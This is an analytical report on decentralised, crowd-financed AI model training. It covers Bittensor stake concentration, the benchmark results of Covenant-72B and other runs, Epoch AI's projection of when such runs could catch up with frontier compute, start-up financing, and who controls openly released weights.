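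Validators have the most power to distort rewards. Bittensor weights their scores by stake and lowers any score that exceeds the highest level supported by at least half of the stake. Suppose that validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake want to give a peer 10%, 12% and 60% of the rewards. The second and third validators, who together hold 60% of the stake, both support at least 12%, so the network reduces the third score to 12%. A validator with more than half of the stake could give a friend 60%, and the other validators could not prevent it.

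Such concentration was common before subnets had their own crypto tokens. Lui and Sun studied 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that the richest 1% of wallets typically held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). That doesn't prove that holding more stake increases rewards, since miners who earn a lot and don't sell will also hold a lot.

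Gauntlet depends even more on one participant, because the validator with the largest stake also supplies the official copy of the model and the list of peers whose work counts. When that validator ran out of memory during the Covenant-72B run, peers could fall out of sync with the shared model. Peers also depend on whoever controls the network's payments. According to Own Your Mind, Covenant AI accused Steeves of using the suspension of emissions to control subnets.

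## How good are the models trained this way, and how far are they from the frontier?

Covenant-72B is the best-documented model that independent owners have trained together over the internet. It came out in March 2026 and performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Recent frontier models probably took 200 to 1,000 times as much computing to train. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised training would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years if both kept growing at their recent rates, but the largest decentralised run has hardly grown since.

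### The runs and their scores

The usual benchmark for these models is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four possible answers, and the model's choice is the one it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25%. The practical maximum is about 93%, according to Understanding AI, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

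If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score gives a rough idea of how much it knows:

**share known = (score − 25) ÷ 75**

A score of 67.1 then means that the model knows about 56% of the answers, and a score of 32.7 means about 10%.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could take part | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7 |
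| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Pluralis's volunteer run | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Anyone | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | One team | – |
| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | 8.6 billion | – | – | Anyone, by contest | 75.3 |

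INTELLECT-1 did about as well as could be expected from the small amount of computing used to train it. Lidin and colleagues compared it with Llama-2-7B, which took 40% more computing to train. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven tests, but by two points or less on four of them. Epoch AI estimates that its overall ability matches that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba model from about the same time that used a similar amount of computing. Training over the internet therefore does not seem to have reduced INTELLECT-1's quality much.

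Consilience, from Nous Research, was trained with almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every test. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run while the work was under way, so a later version may be better.

The volunteer run organised by Pluralis had by far the most machines, with over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. That makes it the best evidence that people without data-centre chips can train a model together, but its model was one of the smallest, at 7.5 billion parameters.

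### Covenant-72B in detail

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama-2-70B and K2, two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360.

| Test | What it covers | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
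| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying basic science facts | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama-2-70B on two tests and lost on five. Its 1.5-point lead on MMLU is small but probably real, since chance moves scores on that test by about 0.4 points. It lost by about four points on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Llama-2-70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Covenant-72B, and with 1.75 times the compute.

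K2 is a fairer comparison because it took only about 14% more computing than Covenant-72B. Their average scores are almost the same, which suggests that a crowd of strangers can train a model roughly as good as one trained in a data centre with the same amount of computing.

But the data also differed, and Covenant-72B probably had the better text. Most of it came from DCLM, a public collection that is unusually good for this kind of test. The researchers who assembled DCLM trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from that collection. By the rule of six, this took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of what Covenant-72B used. Their model, a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, scored 64% on MMLU, which is within about three points of the larger model. They did show it five sample questions before each real one, which usually helps a little, whereas Lidin and colleagues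 showed none.

Covenant-72B's training also ended with 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, including sample instructions, computer code and mathematics. This last stage improved its results on the harder tests and slightly lowered its results on some of the easier ones. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences from Llama-2-70B and K2 to data and training recipes, not to the internet connections. They are probably right, but then data and training recipes would also explain why Covenant-72B scored higher on some tests.

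The fine-tuned chat version's results are more uneven. It scored 64.7% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, against 45.5% for K2's chat version and 40.7% for Llama-2-70B's. It also scored highest on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 26.3%. But on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, it came last of the three with 55.0%, almost 15 points behind K2. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of long step-by-step reasoning, the main skill that developers have added to models since 2024.

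Jack Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark has a potential conflict of interest as a co-founder of Anthropic, but the scores support his view.

#### Seventy contributors or twenty?

Reports on Covenant-72B give two very different participant counts, and both are correct. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) credits more than 70 independent miners, while Clark writes of about 20 peers. The software accepted work from at most 20 peers in each round, and from 16.9 on average. Over the whole run, it accepted work from at least 70 different accounts, because people came and went. The average account therefore contributed for about a quarter of the run.

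Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because a Bittensor account can change owners. But one owner can also hold several accounts, so the number of people could be above or below 70.

### Orion-100B, Teutonic-I and Project Tapestry

Orion-100B, which Cruz calls the largest training run of its kind over the open internet, is the largest only by parameter count. It was a short test of the system, so it used about a hundredth of the compute of INTELLECT-1 and a seven-hundredth of that of Covenant-72B. For the same reason, an MMLU score could not be used to judge the method. The loss fell steadily during the run, and the three copies of the model stayed consistent with one another. Cruz plans to add mixed hardware, interruptible machines and untrusted participants one at a time.

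Teutonic-I is harder to judge. dendriteholdings reports that it beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with less than an eighth of the parameters. Its MMLU score of 75.3 would put it close to Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.9 before post-training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion tokens.

That score is surprisingly high given how little compute the winning entries probably used. The contest paid out an estimated $1.0 million, which would rent enough B200s for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Fewer than one entry in ten won, so if all entries cost about the same, the winning ones used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model of this size on 1 trillion tokens. The DCLM researchers used twice that much compute, and their model scored 11 points lower.

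There are several innocent explanations. Contestants may have spent more than they earned, the first model in the contest may already have had a lot of training, or contestants may have trained their entries on text written by stronger models, which the rules allowed. A less innocent explanation is contamination, where the training text includes the test questions or close copies of them and the model reproduces memorized answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident, because MMLU questions have been on the web since 2020.

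dendriteholdings neither names the 12 datasets that the organisers used to judge entries nor reports any check for contamination. The test settings are missing too, and nobody else has reproduced the results. When the model came out, it even lacked the files that convert text into tokens, without which nobody can run it properly. Until someone repeats the tests, 75.3 is best treated as a claim. It would also say little about training over the internet, because each contestant trained a whole model alone.

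Project Tapestry relies on institutions instead of strangers. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is its chief science adviser. Members are to train a shared model without pooling their data, then build their own versions from it. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports a first result from 1 September 2026, in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights.

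The project reported that halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with the total amount of training unchanged, made the result about a third worse. In the DiLoCo experiments described earlier, exchanging changes a twentieth as often raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The measures may not be comparable, and differences between the sites could also explain part of the contrast. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. However, each site kept training when another dropped out.

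Tapestry also tested whether training a model on a country's own texts would make it reflect that country's culture. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

These were proofs of concept, and the AI Alliance gives no parameter count or benchmark score for them. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would follow no earlier than summer 2027, if the Alliance can find the chips, data and money.

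### Against ordinary open models

DeepSeek-V3, which anyone has been able to download since December 2024, scored 87.1% on MMLU before post-training. By the formula above, it answered about 83% of the questions without guessing, compared with 56% for Covenant-72B. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much computing as training Covenant-72B.

The 20-point gap on MMLU understates how far behind the decentralised models are, because the best open-weights models of late 2026 are far better than DeepSeek-V3 and MMLU can no longer measure the difference. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the practical maximum, and Understanding AI reports that companies have since stopped publishing their scores. Newer tests measure whether a model can write software or carry out a task that takes hours. Covenant-72B would do very poorly on those, because it has a working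 memory of about 8,000 tokens and no training in long reasoning.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. The gap between them was therefore shrinking by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year. In late 2025 the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The time to close that gap is the *t* that solves:

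**4ᵗ = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years**

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of these models would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier. A different starting point, Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1,700 times less than the estimate for Grok 4, gives 5.4 years. If both trends held, they would meet between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

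Epoch AI does not expect these trends to hold, with good reason. The growth rate comes from a 600,000-fold increase that started with very little compute. Dividing the compute of the largest 2025 runs by 600,000 gives a starting point of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single B200 can do in about 20 minutes. It is much easier to make a tiny project 20 times larger than to do the same with one that already costs $1 million.

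Five more years of fivefold annual growth would take the frontier from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the time decentralised training caught up. At the B200 rental price used in earlier sections, that much computing would cost around $3 trillion. Chips will get cheaper, but a decentralised network would still need to raise as much money as the world's richest companies.

#### Folding@home as a ceiling

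To see how far decentralised training could grow, Epoch AI looked at the largest existing networks of other kinds. Folding@home's volunteers reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at their peak. Running at that speed for 100 days would give:

**2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

That is over 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B, and similar to that of GPT-4. The figure is optimistic because it assumes that everyone who volunteered at Folding@home's 2020 peak, when the pandemic gave people an unusual reason to do so, would stay for 100 days. It also leaves out the losses from training many copies of a model. Matching that peak would take about 340 machines with eight B200s each. By Epoch AI's rule, training 340 copies takes about three times as much compute as training one to get the same result, so the model would be as good as one from an ordinary run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

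In another way, the figure is too low to be an upper limit. Renting those 340 machines for 100 days would cost about $40 million, which several foundations could afford. Folding@home's volunteers gave their computing power for free, and a network that pays its participants can gather more.

#### Bitcoin as a ceiling

Like Bittensor, Bitcoin pays computer owners in newly created crypto tokens. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, by multiplying its speed of 943 exahashes per second (943 × 10¹⁸ guesses at a numerical puzzle each second) by a cost of $30 million for each exahash per second. The same sum would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

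Bitcoin's mining chips can perform only one kind of calculation, so they could not train a model, but people have bought $30 billion of mining equipment because the rewards paid for it. Bitcoin creates about 450 new coins a day, worth around $40 million at $90,000 each, roughly the price when Epoch AI published its essay. The miners' full share on Bittensor's Subnet 3 was worth about $100,000 a day at its peak and has since fallen to around $15,000. To offer rewards on Bitcoin's scale, a training network would need buyers for several hundred times the peak value of Subnet 3's daily rewards in crypto tokens, every day for years.

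Even a network as big as Bitcoin would not catch up on this schedule. Its 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is six times the estimate for Grok 4, but only about 1/500 of the compute at which the two trends meet.

The supply of chips is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s worldwide. If spreading the work out caused no losses, one percent of them running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed would match the compute used to train Grok 4. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $750 million.

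#### How long the growth could last

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, and that their current rate of growth could last another three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. The essay seems to have used the rate at which the gap closes, fourfold a year, which gives 2.8 and 6.1 years. On Epoch AI's own assumptions, the growth would stop between early 2027 and late 2028, well before decentralised training caught up.

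Epoch AI's estimate of the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B also looks too high. Epoch put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. That figure almost exactly matches the peak 8-bit speed of 24 machines with eight B200s each, and an average of 24.4 peers were active during the run. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, the accepted peers achieved about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the gap about 4,000-fold.

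### What has happened since

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralised run by compute, using 1.7 times as much as Consilience. It was already in training when Epoch AI published its projection. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, 12 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model came closer, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one foundation paid for the chips it trained on.

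In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, described a plan for a trillion-parameter model from Subnet 3. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 250 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The subnet's next release, Teutonic-I, had less than 1% of the planned number of parameters.

Decentralised training is now growing more slowly than the frontier did in earlier years, which would widen the gap if the frontier kept up that pace. But one year is a short time to judge by, and a single large run could restore the earlier trend.

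The frontier may be closer than Epoch AI thought. Kaplan gives 10²⁶ FLOP as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which would put Covenant-72B about 200 times behind instead of 1,000. If decentralised training returned to 20-fold growth and the frontier grew fivefold, this smaller gap would cut the catch-up time from 5.0 years to 3.8. A run at Folding@home's peak speed would use a fifth of the compute of a model at Kaplan's limit.

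A commenter in the discussion started by backslashN guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 was an exception and took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be about 600 times the computing used to train Covenant-72B. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it needs less computing than its competitors to train models of the same quality, though it has no access to their figures.

### Why a smaller compute gap need not mean a smaller capability gap

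How good a model becomes depends on the amount of computing and on how well the developer uses it. Researchers often combine the two:

**effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency**

Suppose a company once needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a certain model, and better methods now let it train an equally good one with 10²⁶. The gap in training compute between that company and Covenant-72B has shrunk from 1,000-fold to 200-fold. But a network still needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the model unless it adopts the new methods too.

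Companies try to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, was allowed to study internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

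Even published methods may help small projects less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real improvements behave like this, a method that saves Anthropic a lot of computing would save a network of volunteers much less.

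Much of the recent progress has also come from training done after pretraining, while almost all the decentralised projects have concentrated on pretraining itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss at the end of pretraining, according to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The index combines tests run with different settings, so small differences mean little, but this 12-point gap is larger than the 10 points between Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7.

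A network that matched a frontier model's pretraining would still have much of the training left to do, including reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 showed that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining, but it also requires good practice problems, and the best collections are private.

The frontier is also moving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems that help with the research. Volunteer networks can use publicly available AI systems for their own research, but not the stronger ones that companies don't release.

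Decentralised projects still have some easy gains available. A mixture-of-experts design made Marin's training 3.6 times as fast, and Covenant-72B did not use one. A network can also skip pretraining and improve a model that a company has released, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B. This gets the network much closer to the frontier than training from scratch would, but it only works while companies keep releasing such models.

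## Does shared financing spread the ability to build large models?

Shared financing has let a few dozen owners of expensive machines help build a large model. It has done little for people who only want to use one, because companies already give away better models. It has also barely changed who decides what gets built.

### Using a model

A model takes far less hardware to run than to train. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in 2025, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months, or about 737,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1.8 million. The finished model runs on two H200s, or one for a compressed 8-bit version, according to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025). At the same rate, running it would cost $5 an hour or less.

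Unlike INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-3 was not a shared effort. The chips were all in one cluster, and the work started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Z.ai had already pretrained and released. After Prime Intellect's further training, the model scored between 0.3 and 8 points higher than Z.ai's own finished version on the seven tests Prime Intellect reports. But companies such as Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have probably done more than any shared effort to make good models available to people.

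An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues for open computing networks, noting that AI companies retire popular models and restrict access without warning. A downloaded copy of a model protects its user from both, no matter who paid for the training. Shared financing would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights, because people could keep their old copies but someone else would have to train new open models.

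### The price of entry and the price of training

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with eight B200 chips, but Cruz describes it as a run that "almost no one can join". At $50 an hour for the eight chips, staying for all twelve weeks would have cost about $100,000 before any rewards. Each peer in Orion-100B supplied one A100 chip, which costs $1.25 an hour, or about $2,500 for twelve weeks.

So far this has only lowered the price, since Cruz's team rented all of Orion-100B's chips itself. Macrocosmos also runs a public project, Train at Home, that uses the same technology on people's own computers. Cruz says the project could in theory train large models but needs more work to do so at an acceptable speed and quality.

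Macrocosmos also hopes to make training over the internet "economically superior" to training in a data centre, and Cruz sees signs that this may be possible. Entry prices can't settle that. The relevant figure is how much computing a dollar buys, which at peak speed is:

**Eight B200s: 8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 ÷ $50 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar**

**Sixteen A100s: 16 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ÷ $20 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar**

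Each operation therefore costs 44% more on the A100s. Real runs are slower than this, so the next table uses the speeds the projects achieved, counting the time they spent exchanging data. It gives the cost of a run that uses as much compute as Covenant-72B's, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Setup | Share of peak speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| B200s in one data centre | 40% (assumed) | $0.9 million |
| Covenant-72B's peers | 23% | $1.6 million |
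| Orion-100B's chips | 25% | $2.1 million |
| Orion-100B's chips, averaging every 100 steps | 30% | $1.8 million |

Joining Orion-100B would cost a fortieth as much as joining Covenant-72B, but training it would cost about 30% more than training Covenant-72B, and more than twice as much as the same training in a data centre. The 30% figure leaves out Covenant-72B's rejected work, which raises its cost to about $2.4 million. Orion-100B had no strangers taking part, but if it admitted them, it would probably have to reject some work too.

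Finishing the run in twelve weeks would take about 840 A100s. Arranged in chains of 16, they would hold about 53 copies of the model, compared with 17 for Covenant-72B. By Epoch AI's rule for extra copies, that would add about another quarter to the computing needed.

Cruz expects savings from discounts of up to 90% on interruptible machines. An A100 would have to cost about 55 cents an hour, a discount of 56%, to match the data centre in the table. But B200s have a spot market too, where Tunguz reported a price of $2.31 an hour for March 2026. If the data centre paid that price, A100s would need a discount of 84% to match it, before counting any time lost to interruptions.

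Training costs much less on chips that would otherwise sit idle. An A100 draws about 400 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners of idle A100s could supply the whole run for about $115,000 of electricity, though finding the 840 chips needed would be hard.

### Prime Intellect's change of business

Prime Intellect (2024) said at its launch that anyone would be able to contribute computing, money or code to open models and "share in their ownership and benefits". The last step of its "masterplan" was a protocol for collective ownership. The company raised $5.5 million in a round led by Distributed Global and CoinFund, a crypto investment firm. Co-founder Vincent Weisser saw "no middle ground" between universities without enough computers and large Silicon Valley companies working in secret (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered,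 decentralized research platform*).

Prime Intellect raised another $15 million in early 2025 in a round led by Founders Fund. At the time, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) described the company's product as a peer-to-peer protocol. The company's own page on the round, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack*, now describes a platform for training, testing and deploying AI agents.

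That platform has become a large business. Prime Intellect rents out GPUs and helps other companies train and run their own models. Its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports over 6,000 customers and annualised revenue of more than $100 million. In July 2026 the company raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform*, 2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined. The round nearly matched the $145 million that Kryś and colleagues had counted for the field's most prominent start-ups combined.

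Customer revenue probably explains the change. Thirty contributors supplied about $120,000 worth of computing for INTELLECT-1, and customers now pay the company that much every eleven hours.

Prime Intellect's July announcement still mentions ownership, but the owners are now its customers, whom it invites to "train frontier models you own". The original plan may survive in some form. *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, by defi-kai, describes a crypto token that would give holders a say in governance and a claim on shared models, but the token is on a test network, where tokens normally have no monetary value. In October 2026, Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* called the company a "neocloud", the industry's word for newer firms that rent out AI computing.

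### Other investors, and who decides what gets built

Pluralis, which organised the volunteer run with over 1,700 GPUs, has also relied on venture capital. In March 2025, before it had a product, it raised $7.6 million from a group led by CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the investors received shares and a warrant, which entitles them to crypto tokens if Pluralis ever issues any.

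Venture capital can pay engineers before there is anything to sell, which volunteers can't do. But investors want a return, and a free model doesn't provide one by itself. Investors can also finance large open models without a crowd of contributors. According to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026), the American start-up Arcee AI built an open model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million. The model is more than five times the size of Covenant-72B, and investors now value the company at over $1 billion.

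Lending a machine gives its owner little say over the model. Covenant-72B's developers chose its size, design and training text, and machine owners who disagreed could only leave. Teutonic's contestants have more freedom, but the organisers choose the test that decides who wins. Marin runs its experiments in the open, so outsiders can criticise a design before the team commits to it and have some influence without paying.

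Projects meant to reduce dependence on a few AI companies depend heavily on one chip company, Nvidia. It has invested in Prime Intellect, its chief executive's foundation paid for Marin's largest run, and Covenant-72B's peers needed its chips. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) also cites Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights. There is no sign that Nvidia has used its position to steer what the projects build.

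### Does it matter whether networks catch up?

Clark thinks that distributed training could change the political economy of AI by moving the frontier from "compute singletons", such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to a "larger federated collective". Distributed training would first have to catch up, since by Clark's count Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips and a modern frontier model on tens to hundreds of thousands. More modestly, models trained this way might run on people's own devices while proprietary models dominate the cloud. A crowd can afford to train models small enough for a phone, but companies can also train them cheaply and give them away.

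Better methods of training over long distances would help large companies too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a single developer that links data centres along 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, with 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs. These data centres could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the estimated compute of Grok 4 and about 100,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

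Jake Brukhman, CoinFund's founder, is far more optimistic. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he describes decentralised networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China that is closing the gap faster than either. The article discloses that CoinFund invests in such networks. Epoch AI's growth rates from 2025 gave the claim about speed some support, but the largest decentralised run has hardly grown since. Brukhman also writes that contributors are training "frontier-scale models", although Covenant-72B used at least 200 times less compute than recent frontier models probably did.

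The title is also misleading. Orion-100B's chips were in five data centres, and few people have eight B200s at home. These runs show that developers don't need to put all their chips in one large data centre, which is a much weaker claim than the title's.

Brukhman makes a stronger argument about money, writing that roughly 80% of American AI start-ups now build on China's open models and that the economics of those models are shaky. A company that gives its model away does have trouble recovering the cost of training it. A network can instead pass that cost to buyers of its crypto token, but only while they keep buying.

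The Decentralization Research Center doubts that alternatives need to match the frontier. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen draw on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. Many of their interviewees build these alternatives and so have reason to be hopeful about them.

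Ramp, a corporate credit card provider and Prime Intellect customer, trained a 35-billion-parameter model that searches spreadsheets more accurately than Anthropic's much more general Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence comes from Ramp and Prime Intellect, which both profit from the result, and it covers one narrow task. Still, a business with many such tasks could depend less on Anthropic without training a model close to the frontier.

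Whether crowds can finance large models depends on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures, which differ in how much capital a developer needs and whether models become interchangeable. If capable models are cheap to build but interchangeable, crowds could afford one but would have little reason to pay for it. If frontier models keep getting more expensive, crowds can't afford them. Shared financing has the best prospects in the "Specialized Frontiers" future, where models are cheap enough to build and different enough that people want one of their own. Both conditions already held for Unstable Diffusion's 867 backers.

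### Concentrated power and dangerous models

If only a few companies can build the most capable models, they can decide who uses them, for what and on what terms. A government could also pressure a handful of companies much more easily than hundreds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August 2026 that treating extreme concentration as the only safe path "seems inherently problematic". Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, agrees, but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust with delivering the alternative.

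Spreading the ability to build has a cost that spreading the use of a supervised service does not. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut people off, but nobody can recall published weights. More developers also means more chances for a bad decision. Suppose that each developer of a powerful model has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. With one developer the risk is 5%, but with ten who judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is:

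**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

Both the benefit and the danger are small so far. Anyone could already download better models than Covenant-72B when it came out, so its release added little danger and took little power from the leading companies. A network that trained models as capable as those companies' best would add much more danger and take much more power from them.

Competition and the risk of misuse don't have to rise together. A model that searches spreadsheets weakens a large company's hold on its customers and is no use to a terrorist, while one fine-tuned to help design pathogens would be very dangerous without making the market more competitive. The kind of model people build with shared money therefore matters more than how many people can build one. Vance-Law and Bligen find that most of the alternatives they studied fall outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems. That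 is reassuring about those projects, but small and specialised models can still be dangerous.

There are also ways to limit the power of AI companies without training rival models. An essay that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs* predicts that community-run models will never match those of the leading companies. It puts more hope in the many institutions that use AI. If each set its own conditions, the companies would have to satisfy all of them instead of winning over a single regulator. Hospitals, universities and unions could do this now, with no training budget. This approach would leave frontier training as concentrated as before, and the essay still relies on governments to limit dangerous capabilities.

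## Who controls a model that many people paid for?

People who pay for a shared model rarely control it. The organisers usually decide what to train and when to publish, and once the weights are public, nobody can take them back. When Stability AI and Runway disagreed over Stable Diffusion 1.5, the company that held a copy of the weights prevailed. On Bittensor, three keyholders can change the rules for everyone else. Pluralis is trying to build models that no participant can copy, but so far it has kept the decisive parts of the system under its own control.

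### Before, at and after release

Before release, someone has to choose the training text and the design, and decide whether to stop a run that goes wrong. At release, someone chooses the licence and the date, and either does the safety work or skips it. After release, the developers of an open-weights model can influence only later versions and their own services.

Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I are both released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the models without asking or paying, as long as they pass on the licence and mark the files they have changed. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so people who already have a model keep their rights even if the developers delete the download page or choose a stricter licence for their next model.

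Even a revocable licence would not let the developers recall copies of Covenant-72B that people already have, since the model takes up about 145 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developers also cannot protect the behaviour they trained into it, because a stranger could redo all of their fine-tuning for about $13,000 at the B200 rental price.

Some owners try to keep more control through the licence. Stable Diffusion's licence requires anyone who distributes an altered version to pass on its list of banned uses. But the files work equally well for people who ignore the terms, so the owner would have to find and sue them to enforce the licence.

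### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits the research to Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, though Stability had paid for the computing. The two companies' dispute over version 1.5 took place partly in public, in a discussion that a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, opened in *Legal issue(s)*:

1. Runway published the weights on its Hugging Face page. Hugging Face's log of edits to the page has entries from 20 October 2022.
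2. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove them, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property.
3. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. It did not know what agreements they had with each other.
4. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for its "compute donation".
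5. Stability's lawyers withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

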